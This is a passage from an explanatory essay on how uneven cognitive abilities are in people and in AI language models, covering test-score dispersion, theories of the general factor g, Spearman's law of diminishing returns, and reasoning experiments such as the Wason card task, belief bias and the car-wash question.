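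score = √r × g + √(1 − r) × s

Here g is the same for all of one person's tests, s is different for each test, and both vary across people with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Two tests have only g in common, so they correlate at r, and g explains a share r of the variation in each. Because g adds the same amount to all of a person's scores, the differences between those scores come entirely from s, and they spread around the person's own mean with a variance of 1 − r.

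If g explains 40% of the variation in test scores, the other 60% makes people's profiles uneven. When different people's scores on a single test have a standard deviation of 1, a typical person's scores on different tests have a standard deviation of √0.6, or 0.77, around their own mean.

If a person's 32 test scores were independent draws from a normal curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would be 4.14 standard deviations. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.4, the expected gap falls to 4.14 × √0.6, or 3.2. Under the same assumptions, 63% of people would have a gap of more than 3 standard deviations, close to the 66% that Schretlen and colleagues found.

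| Correlation between every pair of tests | Spread of a person's scores around their own mean | Expected gap, 10 tests | Expected gap, 32 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The match with Schretlen's 66% is probably partly coincidence. The correlation of 0.4 is a typical figure, not one measured in that study, and some of the 32 scores came from the same test, so they were presumably more alike than the rest. The model also fails to account for the most uneven person. If it were right, the chance that at least one of 197 people would have a gap of 6.1 or more would be about 1 in 400. One likely reason is that scores on many clinical tests do not follow a normal curve. Nearly all healthy people do well on an easy test, so someone who does badly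 can be four or five standard deviations below the mean.

Still, the general point does not depend on the exact numbers. For the expected gap between a person's highest and lowest scores on 32 tests to fall to one standard deviation, every pair of tests would have to correlate at about 0.94. Many tests correlate less than that with themselves when the same people take them twice.

The arithmetic also explains why low scores are so common in healthy people. Someone who is exactly average on g and takes 32 tests that correlate with each other at 0.4 has about a 58% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on one or more of them. A neurologist who tested such a person after a bump on the head could easily take the low score as a sign of brain damage.

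### How to measure unevenness

Some of the observed gap is measurement error. A person may misread an instruction on one test and guess correctly by luck on another. If such errors account for 20% of the variation in each score, they make up a third of the 60% that is variation within a person. Without them, the expected gap on 32 tests would fall from 3.2 to about 2.6.

Salthouse and Soubelet, in *Heterogeneous Ability Profiles May Be a Unique Indicator of Impending Cognitive Decline* (2014), reduced measurement error by averaging scores. They gave people 12 tests, three each for memory, speed, reasoning and spatial ability, averaged the three scores for each ability, and took the standard deviation of each person's four averages. Two participants, aged 44 and 47, had almost the same overall mean, but one had a standard deviation of 0.94 and the other 0.21. Among 294 people aged 65 or over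 whose abilities later changed by a typical amount, the standard deviation averaged 0.48, which means a gap of roughly one standard deviation between a person's best and worst ability. People therefore remain uneven even when error has mostly averaged out.

The 58 people of similar age whose abilities later declined the most had an average unevenness of 0.59 at the start. Unusual unevenness may therefore be an early sign of decline, but the two groups overlapped far too much for anyone to diagnose an individual this way. Unevenness also does not seem to be a normal part of getting older. Schretlen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between age and the gap, but the correlation between age and unevenness was only 0.05 across the 4,775 adults in Salthouse and Soubelet's larger sample.

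The gap between a person's best and worst scores is easy to understand, but it uses only two scores and grows with the number of tests, as the table shows. A person who takes 32 tests will look more uneven than one who takes ten, even if their abilities vary equally. The standard deviation of a person's scores avoids this problem. A fair comparison of people and AI models needs either the same number of tests for both or a measure, such as the standard deviation, that doesn't depend on the number of tests.

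Researchers also use the word "variability" for different things. In *Intraindividual variability, how do I measure thee?*, Wall, Litson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. They gave 238 American college students three mathematical tasks, such as placing fractions on a number line, and three tasks of attention and memory. They distinguished "dispersion", how much a person's scores vary across tasks, from "inconsistency", how much a person's response times vary from trial to trial within a task. Schretlen's gap measures dispersion. A student who was good at fractions and bad at remembering letters, but who responded at a steady speed within each task, would have high dispersion and low inconsistency.

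The students' dispersion added little information beyond their average scores. In 5 of 12 analyses, dispersion was related to scores on separate tests of mathematics or reading, but the relationship disappeared in all five once Wall and colleagues took account of each student's average score on the tasks. Inconsistency on the two memory tasks, by contrast, sometimes predicted achievement even after they took account of the score. The results also depended on which tasks went into the measure.

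Wall and colleagues recommend that researchers say which type of variability they mean, justify their choice of tasks, and report the average score as well. The average matters partly because a very easy battery can make people look even, since someone who gets every question right on every test cannot do better on one than another. The choice of tasks also affects how even people look. Ten vocabulary tests would make almost anyone's abilities look even, and adding a singing test would change that for many people.

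### Four explanations of the general factor

Spearman explained the positive manifold by proposing that all mental tests draw on one common cause. Later candidates for that cause include brain size, working memory and how fast the brain handles information. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this idea with a set of cheap thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. An economic index, by contrast, summarises many correlated numbers without causing any of them. Factor analysis can produce a g in either case. Their main objection to the common-cause theory is that, after a century of research, nobody has agreed on what the cause is.

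Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor, or g, could appear without any common cause. He assumed that each test uses a large sample of the mind's many small processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes and each test uses 400 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 160 processes, or 40% of those each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.4. A psychologist who analysed the results would find a g that explained 40% of the variation, though no process was common to all the tests.

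The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they ought to use few processes. They also objected that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks must have a lot in common. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. They also think some overlap between tests is inevitable, because nobody has managed to build a test that measures only one thing.

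A third explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to reason about what people tell her, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), called this mutualism and borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence. The growth rate of each ability x is:

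growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, K, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The constant a sets the speed of this growth. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, and M is the strength of that help.

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2, each stops growing when it equals its own limit plus 0.2 times the other ability. A child whose limits are both 5 will end up with 6.25 in each. Another child, with a limit of 10 for vocabulary and 5 for reasoning, will reach 11.5 in vocabulary and 7.3 in reasoning. She reasons better than the first child only because she knows more words. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated, the abilities would correlate at about 0.38.

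The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued that, if mutualism is right, g should be weak in young children and strengthen as their abilities support one another. He tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) with data from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The strength of g rose slightly up to about age ten, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he acknowledged important limitations. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

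Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a fourth explanation in 2016, process overlap theory, which is a modern version of Thomson's. They argue that tests draw on two kinds of mental process. Some processes handle only one type of material, such as words or shapes. Others, called executive processes, control attention and keep information in mind, and many different tests require them. In this theory, tests correlate mainly because they share executive processes, and g summarizes the correlations rather than causing them.

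Test scores alone may never be enough to tell which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with a single g and equal loadings. They also think more than one explanation could be partly right.

### Which explanations brain injuries count against

The theories differ about what should happen when one ability is damaged. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (2021), Protzko and Colom argue that injuries confined to one part of the cortex impair only particular abilities, and that a good theory of g has to allow for this. They conclude that the evidence counts against mutualism and other network models, and against theories in which tests share processes. They think it fits theories that combine a common cause with separate specific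 abilities, because an injury can then damage a specific ability without affecting g. One version of Thomson's theory may also fit.

Suppose an injury cuts the vocabulary limit of the second child in our example from 10 to 2. According to the equation, her vocabulary will eventually fall to 3.1, and her reasoning will fall from 7.3 to 5.6 because it has lost some of its support. Mutualism therefore does not seem to fit patients with severe aphasia who still reason well. However, a defender of mutualism could reply that abilities support one another mainly while they are growing, so an adult who has already learned to reason might lose her vocabulary without losing her reasoning.

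Thomson's theory has a similar difficulty if the shared processes are scattered at random. An injury that destroyed 100 of the 400 processes used in one test would also destroy about 40 of those used in any other, so performance on every test should fall. The theory can explain a specific loss only if the processes that one test uses, and others do not, lie close together in the brain.

The argument is weaker against Kovacs and Conway's theory, which includes processes that serve only one type of material. An injury to those processes alone should cause a loss limited to that material. An injury to the executive processes should instead lower scores on many tests, which fits Woolgar and colleagues' finding that damage to certain frontal and parietal regions reduces people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

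Larger studies of patients suggest that "local, not global" is too simple. Sozer and colleagues analysed up to 23 test scores from each of 473 people with brain injuries in Iowa, and mapped which injuries were associated with poor language, memory, speed and spatial ability. The maps for different abilities looked less alike once the researchers removed the influence of g. Low g was associated with damage to a region where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to the connections beneath the left cortex.

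A common cause located in those places would explain the result, but so would a set of processes that many tests share. *Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents* (2020), an earlier study of 402 patients, analyzed their test scores statistically and found that g matched working memory but not the other abilities. That fits Kovacs and Conway's emphasis on executive processes, although working memory might itself be the common cause. The dissociations rule out the simplest form of Spearman's idea, in which only g matters, but Spearman himself thought that every test also needed a specific ability of its own.

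## Whether abilities separate at high intelligence

In 1927 Spearman proposed a "law of diminishing returns", which Fogarty and Stankov (1995) quote in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”*: the more g a person already has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments in it". *How Specific Abilities Might Throw ‘g’ a Curve* compares g to fuel. People with little g do badly at everything that needs it, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. People with plenty of g are held back by other things, such as a poor memory for words, which affect only some abilities.

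If abilities separate at high intelligence, a mathematics score will predict other abilities less accurately for a brilliant mathematician than for an average person.

### Correlations at different levels of IQ

Psychologists had largely forgotten the law by 1989, when Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel tested it on the large samples used to set norms for the Wechsler intelligence tests. They sorted people into five bands by their score on one part of the test, then, within each band, averaged the correlations between the parts. Richard Lynn did a similar analysis of Scottish children in 1992. The average correlations in the table come from *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996).

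| IQ band | Adults | Children | Scottish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78–92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93–107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108–122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In all three samples the correlations were strongest in the lowest band and did not fall further above an IQ of about 122. The arithmetic used earlier for test batteries converts these correlations into expected gaps between a person's best and worst scores. For an adult who took ten tests, the gap would be about 31 IQ points in the lowest band, 37 in the next and 40 in the highest, assuming that scores on each test were equally spread out in every band. The gap for very bright adults would therefore be only about three points wider than for adults slightly below average.

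Fogarty and Stankov suggest that scores correlate more strongly in the lowest band because a person whose brain is hardly functioning will do poorly on every ability. Nothing comparable forces all of a very able person's abilities to be good.

Deary and colleagues looked for the effect within the normal range, using eight tests taken by 10,535 Irish pupils, most of them aged 14 to 17. They selected groups who averaged the equivalent of about IQ 90 or 110 on one test, and matched the groups for age and for how much their members varied. Then they measured how much of the variation in the other seven tests could be explained by a single factor. When they selected pupils by verbal reasoning, the factor explained 43.6% in the less able group and 36.2% in the more able one (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021, *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average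 performance*). The difference was similar when they selected pupils by spatial or numerical ability. If every pair of tests correlated equally, the verbal figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26.

A researcher using a single pair of tests would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the number needed.

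In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, Blum and Holling (2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. On average, correlations between tests fell as ability rose, as the law predicts. The effect was nearly constant over the century, so it does not seem to be specific to one period's tests. Correlations also rose with the age of the people tested. However, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, note that only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed the law.

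In *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence*, Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2022) limited their review to 51 studies whose methods they considered sound, covering 264,300 people. Most of the studies supported Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that abilities are less strongly correlated at higher intelligence, in both children and adults. They thought the effects were large enough to matter in practice.

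### Tests that are too easy

Able people's scores may correlate weakly only because the tests are too easy for them. In the invented example below, five able pupils take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, each with 30 questions that get steadily harder. Each pupil answers every question correctly up to some point and none after it. The last two columns show what they would have scored if both tests had stopped at question 20.

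| Pupil | Vocabulary, 30 questions | Arithmetic, 30 questions | Vocabulary, 20 questions | Arithmetic, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 19 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Grace | 21 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Hugo | 23 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Iris | 26 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Jack | 28 | 28 | 20 | 20 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.90 on the long tests but at −0.25 on the short ones, because three of the pupils got everything right on the short tests and the other two each lost one mark. Weaker pupils who did not reach question 20 would score the same on both versions. A researcher who used the short tests could therefore find a strong correlation among weak pupils and none among able ones, even if the true correlation was the same in both groups.

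Fogarty and Stankov compare this to ranking weightlifters by having them lift moderate weights, which all the strong ones can lift. They predicted that harder tasks would reverse the law, and tested this on 45 boys aged about 15, who had to do two tests at once, such as finding shapes hidden in a figure while listening for a changed note in a tune. Scores on the two double tasks correlated at 0.44 among the 25 boys with IQs above 112, and at −0.02 among the 20 with IQs below 88.

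This result is the opposite of what Spearman predicted, but the evidence is weak because there were so few boys. Fogarty and Stankov report that the difference was significant on a one-sided test, but the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.06. Their second study used four speed tests that were easy for everyone and found similar correlations among 28 high scorers and 29 low scorers. Neither study was large enough to rule out modestly lower correlations among high scorers.

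### Groups that are too alike

Correlations also depend on how much the people in a group differ. If two tests correlate at 0.4 in the whole population because both depend on g, they will correlate at only 0.14 in a group where the standard deviation of g is half as large. Test scores will therefore correlate weakly within a narrow band of able people whether or not the law is true.

Sorting people by their total score lowers the correlation between abilities even further. Among people whose vocabulary and arithmetic scores add up to 100, anyone who scores 60 on one must score 40 on the other, so the correlation is −1. Detterman and Daniel avoided this problem by sorting people by their score on a single part of the test. The cutoffs for their lowest and highest bands were equally far from the average. If IQ follows a normal curve, scores should vary about equally within those two bands,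 so a narrow range cannot easily explain why the adult correlation was 0.56 in the lowest band and 0.26 in the highest.

Statisticians have formulas for correcting a correlation when the people in a group are too alike. Deary and colleagues object that these formulas assume the same relationship between the tests at every level of ability, which contradicts the law, so they matched their Irish groups instead.

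### Skewed scores

Scores are skewed when they have a longer tail on one side. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, most people score fairly well and a minority score far lower. The scores in the lower half are then more spread out, which can make correlations there look stronger.

Illness or boredom can have a similar effect. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test scores in which a disturbance such as low motivation, illness or trouble with the language affected some people more than others. This was enough to produce the pattern Spearman described. A child who has flu on the day of the tests may do badly on all of them, and so add to the correlation among low scorers.

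Very small distortions in scores can matter in large samples. Korneev and colleagues created one dataset in which the law held and two in which it did not. In one of those two, they slightly stretched the low scores and compressed the high ones, so that a score 2 standard deviations below the mean moved to 2.11 below, and a score 2 above moved to 1.91 above. A modern statistical method could not clearly distinguish the real effect from the distortions.

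### Newer methods

Some researchers avoid dividing people into groups. In nonlinear factor analysis, which Elliot Tucker-Drob applied to the law in 2009, they fit a curve to everyone's scores at once:

score = a × g + b × g² + other influences

If b is zero, a given increase in g raises the score by the same amount at every level of g. The law predicts that b is negative, in which case the same increase raises the score less when g is already high.

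In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) applied this method to existing scores from 17,979 American children, tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. Of 34 estimates of b, 26 were negative, six did not differ reliably from zero and two were positive. For fifth-grade mathematics, a was 0.843 and b was −0.120. A rise in g from one standard deviation below average to the average would therefore raise a child's mathematics score by 0.96 standard deviations, but an equal rise from the average would raise it by only 0.72. For fifth-grade reading, b was almost zero, so g had nearly the same effect at every level.

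Both positive estimates came from tests given at the start of kindergarten, one of reading and one of repeating numbers backwards. These tests may have been too hard for many five-year-olds, which would hide differences among the weakest children, just as an easy test hides differences among the strongest.

Results from the Wechsler tests conflict. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) applied nonlinear factor analysis to German samples with 4,129 people and found support for the law at all ages, especially among young adults. Earlier norms for children and adults in the United States, Canada and Australia, and for Dutch adults, did not support it.

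Studies of young children have often found little evidence that abilities separate at high intelligence. Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, found no statistical difference in these correlations between high- and low-IQ French children aged four to nine. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. A single factor explained more of the variation in scores in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to be significant. The effect may be weaker in childhood, since a few of the studies in the 2022 review found it grew with age.

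Researchers now look for two other signs: g scores with a longer tail at the low end, and test scores that stray further from what g predicts among abler people. Sorjonen and colleagues examined both in data on intelligence tests, reaction times, Olympic decathlon results and people's incomes. Both signs depended on whether people with high average scores had more or less variable scores than others, but in opposite directions, so data with one sign tended to lack the other. When they divided the data into 2,469 overlapping subsamples, only about 1%, weighted by size, had both. This may explain why studies that require both signs have supported the law inconsistently. Sorjonen and colleagues also think the law itself may be a statistical artefact, but do not claim to have shown this.

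Fitting a curve avoids the problems of dividing people into groups, but the shape of the curve still depends on the scale of the test. Getting five more questions right may take a much bigger improvement in ability near the top of a test than near the middle, and nobody can calculate how much bigger from the total scores alone.

School results can even show the opposite of the law. In *Academic Profile Development*, Breit, Brunner and colleagues followed 1,848 pupils in Luxembourg from fifth to seventh grade and found that those who scored higher on standardised tests of German, French and mathematics also scored more evenly across the three subjects. Schools expect good pupils to work at every subject, which might make their results more alike even if their abilities are not.

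### Mathematical and verbal tilt

Very able people can still differ a great deal in what they are best at. Psychologists call the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores their "tilt". David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues studied it in American children from the top 1% of ability, who took the SAT, a college admissions test, at about age 12. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) summarises what they found when the children grew up. The sum of the two scores predicted how much people achieved, for example in income and education, while the tilt predicted which field they achieved it in. People whose mathematical score was the higher of the two more often took science and engineering degrees or registered patents, while those whose verbal score was higher more often took humanities degrees, wrote books or became journalists.

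Coyle and colleagues found the same pattern in a representative sample of young Americans, although they could calculate tilt only for those who had taken an admissions test. The average effect of tilt on college subjects and jobs was about 0.35. If this figure is a correlation, tilt accounts for about 12% of the variation, so many people with a mathematical tilt do not become engineers.

Coyle attributes tilt to how people divide their time, since hours spent on mathematics can't be spent on reading. In his studies, people with a mathematical tilt did worse on other verbal tests than expected from their g. Part of this trade-off may be arithmetical, because once researchers remove what a set of tests has in common, a person who scores above the expected level on some of them will tend to score below it on others.

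Coyle also expected tilt to be more pronounced among gifted people, as the law implies. But a large tilt among gifted children is not in itself evidence for the law, because selecting children for one ability can make them seem unusually specialised. A programme might admit children for their mathematics alone, from a population where mathematical and verbal scores correlate at 0.6 at every level of ability. Children who just reach the top 1% in mathematics are 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in that subject, but their verbal scores will average only 1.4 above the mean, a gap of about 14 IQ points. Children with average mathematics scores will have no such gap on average.

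### How far the trend can be extended

Within the ordinary range of ability, the average correlation between tests is probably about 0.1 lower among very able people than among people of below-average ability, and some of that difference may come from the tests themselves. Correlations are still positive in the highest ability band that Detterman and Daniel studied, so an able person's score on one test still helps predict their scores on others.

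The same data can support very different predictions about higher levels of ability. The average IQs in the lowest and highest bands of adults were probably about 71 and 129. A straight line through the correlations for those two bands would reach zero at an IQ of about 180, a level that fewer than one person in ten million would reach on a normal curve. But a line through the two highest bands would never reach zero, because the correlation rises slightly between them, from 0.25 to 0.26. Researchers cannot find enough people with such high IQs to test these predictions, and most existing tests would be too easy for them.

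The predictions also depend on why the correlations fall. If the cause is easy tests, harder ones should restore the strong correlations. If able people have more g than most tasks require, the correlations might keep falling, but only on tasks that don't get harder. If the fall mostly reflects conditions that damage many abilities at once in people with very low IQs, it is not evidence about people or machines that outperform everyone in the sample.

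## Reasoning experiments: how content and wording change performance

Test batteries compare a person's scores on different tasks, whereas experiments on content and wording look for unevenness within a single one.

### Four cards and a rule

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known problem of this kind in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

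The answer is D and 7. A D with anything but a 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. The 3 doesn't need to be turned over, because other letters may have a 3 too. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. Fewer than 10% pick the right pair, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that even academic mathematicians solve such problems less than half the time.

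Now suppose that each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The logical form is the same as before, with beer in place of D and 16 in place of 7. But most people see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem like this in 1982, about three-quarters got it right.

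If 75% of people can solve the bar problem and at most 10% can solve the letter problem, at least 65% must be able to solve the first but not the second.

The two tasks also differ in that people have to find out whether the letter rule is true, whereas in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. Some psychologists think people have special mechanisms for reasoning about what others are allowed to do. A simpler possibility is that people know from experience whose age to check. On either account, someone could solve the bar problem without a general understanding of "if".

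Wrong answers to the letter problem seem to come largely from matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards the rule mentions. If the rule says that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, the same tendency leads people to the correct cards, D and 3. Someone who tested them only on this version would think they understood the logic well.

### Believable conclusions and different wordings

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen and colleagues give this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People often call this argument valid. They are much less likely to accept this one: all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid because the readers in the second premise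 may not include any students.

Psychologists call this belief bias. According to Lampinen and colleagues, people in a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also sometimes rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

Wording can matter even when the facts are identical. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third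 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same.

If the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, unlike calling an invalid argument valid. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that some people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions are not equivalent.

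### People and language models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models had the same content effects as people. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave them to both models and people. The final version of the study came out in 2024, but the models it tested (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5) are now several generations old.

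The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both people and models did well, and their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the correct answer was believable. Syllogisms were harder, and people and all the models were more accurate on them when the correct answer was believable.

In the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guesser would be right one time in six. People as a group did no better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and gained more from realistic rules. A second group of people, who could earn a bonus for correct answers, did not do significantly better than the first. Realistic content evidently doesn't always help people as much as it helped Griggs and Cox's students.

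In the first two tasks, the models also tended to be less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer. But in the Wason task, people and models made different mistakes. People more often chose the two cards that matched the rule, or both cards for the same half of the rule. The models more often included a card like the F, to which the rule does not apply. Some of these differences depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers, so they are weak evidence about how the models reason.

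### Belief bias in newer models

More recent models often write out their reasoning before answering, which greatly reduces belief bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms about things like dogs and labradors. The table gives the percentage of syllogisms that two of the models judged correctly, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

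| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, implausible | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, plausible | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, an implausible conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39 percentage points, and a plausible one lowered its accuracy on invalid arguments by 31. Its content effect is the average of the two, 35 points. Reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, which its developers had trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 21 points to less than 2.

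Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause of the content effect inside the models. In each model's internal activity, they found one direction that separated arguments the model labeled valid from those it labeled invalid, and another that did the same for statements it labeled true or false. The similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Pushing a model's activity along the "true" direction could make it label an invalid argument valid. Models with more similar directions had larger content effects, and separating the two directions reduced the effect and improved accuracy.

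*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The difference was less than 2 points for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The larger figure probably has little to do with belief. About three-quarters of the conclusions counted as unbelievable, because the set included many arguments made of nonsense words. Based on the published totals, a model that rejected every argument would get 78% right when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. It would appear to have a 52-point bias even though it ignored the content. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so it was close to rejecting everything.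 The result for the best models is more trustworthy, because they made few errors of any kind.

Other researchers have tried to remove the effect by giving the logic to a separate program. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates each sentence into a formula and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The believability of the conclusion cannot affect the prover, though the translation can still go wrong. The system was an entry in a competition that penalises content effects. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the competition divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a content effect of 1 on its scale reduces a system's score by 41%.

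### The card problem in newer models

Reasoning models still do clearly better on the card problem when its rule is about conduct than when it is arbitrary. Abe and colleagues gave nine models 80 problems about what people must or must not do and 80 about arbitrary pairings, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments. All nine did better on the rules about conduct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 100% of those right and 70% of the arbitrary ones, while Qwen3-32B got 99% and 60%. Showing the models one worked example of each kind did not close the gap.

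Some of the gap may come from how the problems were written. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, its other side does not have a word for a feeling. The cards showed a note, a percentage sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer was the percentage sign and "Sad", but gpt-oss-120b also chose "Fast". That choice is sensible because "Fast" is not a musical note, so a feeling word on its back would break the rule. You can rule it out only if you know that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, which the published example prompt does not mention.

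On arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose each of the two required cards at least 95% of the time, so it mostly erred by turning over extra cards. The rules about conduct never led it to do this. The models' content effect may therefore be smaller than the 30-point gap suggests.

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic

Some models' mistakes seem less human. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. The remarks lowered accuracy substantially, by as much as 65% for one model.

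People can make similar mistakes, especially at school. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked young pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the numbers. They may have assumed that a teacher's question must have an answer. A model trained on textbook problems might likewise learn to use every number it is given.

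The models Mirzadeh tested are now two years old. More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, added irrelevant remarks, such as the colour of a couch's cover, to questions about everyday decisions. The remarks changed the results of ten models by no more than about two percentage points. But a colour is less likely to mislead a model than an extra number in an arithmetic problem, so this is only indirect evidence that the earlier weakness has gone.

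### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, the same mistake as in the earlier repair-shop example. When the company Opper AI later tested 53 models, only five consistently gave the right answer.

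*BrainBench* (2026) reports that models averaged 40% accuracy on problems of this kind. It argues that the models have learned that a car must be present to be washed but fail to apply this, because walking is usually the best way to reach somewhere nearby.

Li and colleagues note that even a correct answer is hard to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it usually chooses the more cautious option. To separate these explanations, they wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removed the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model's "selectivity" is how often it chooses the more demanding option when that option is necessary, minus how often it does so when it is not. A model that always answers "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

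| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

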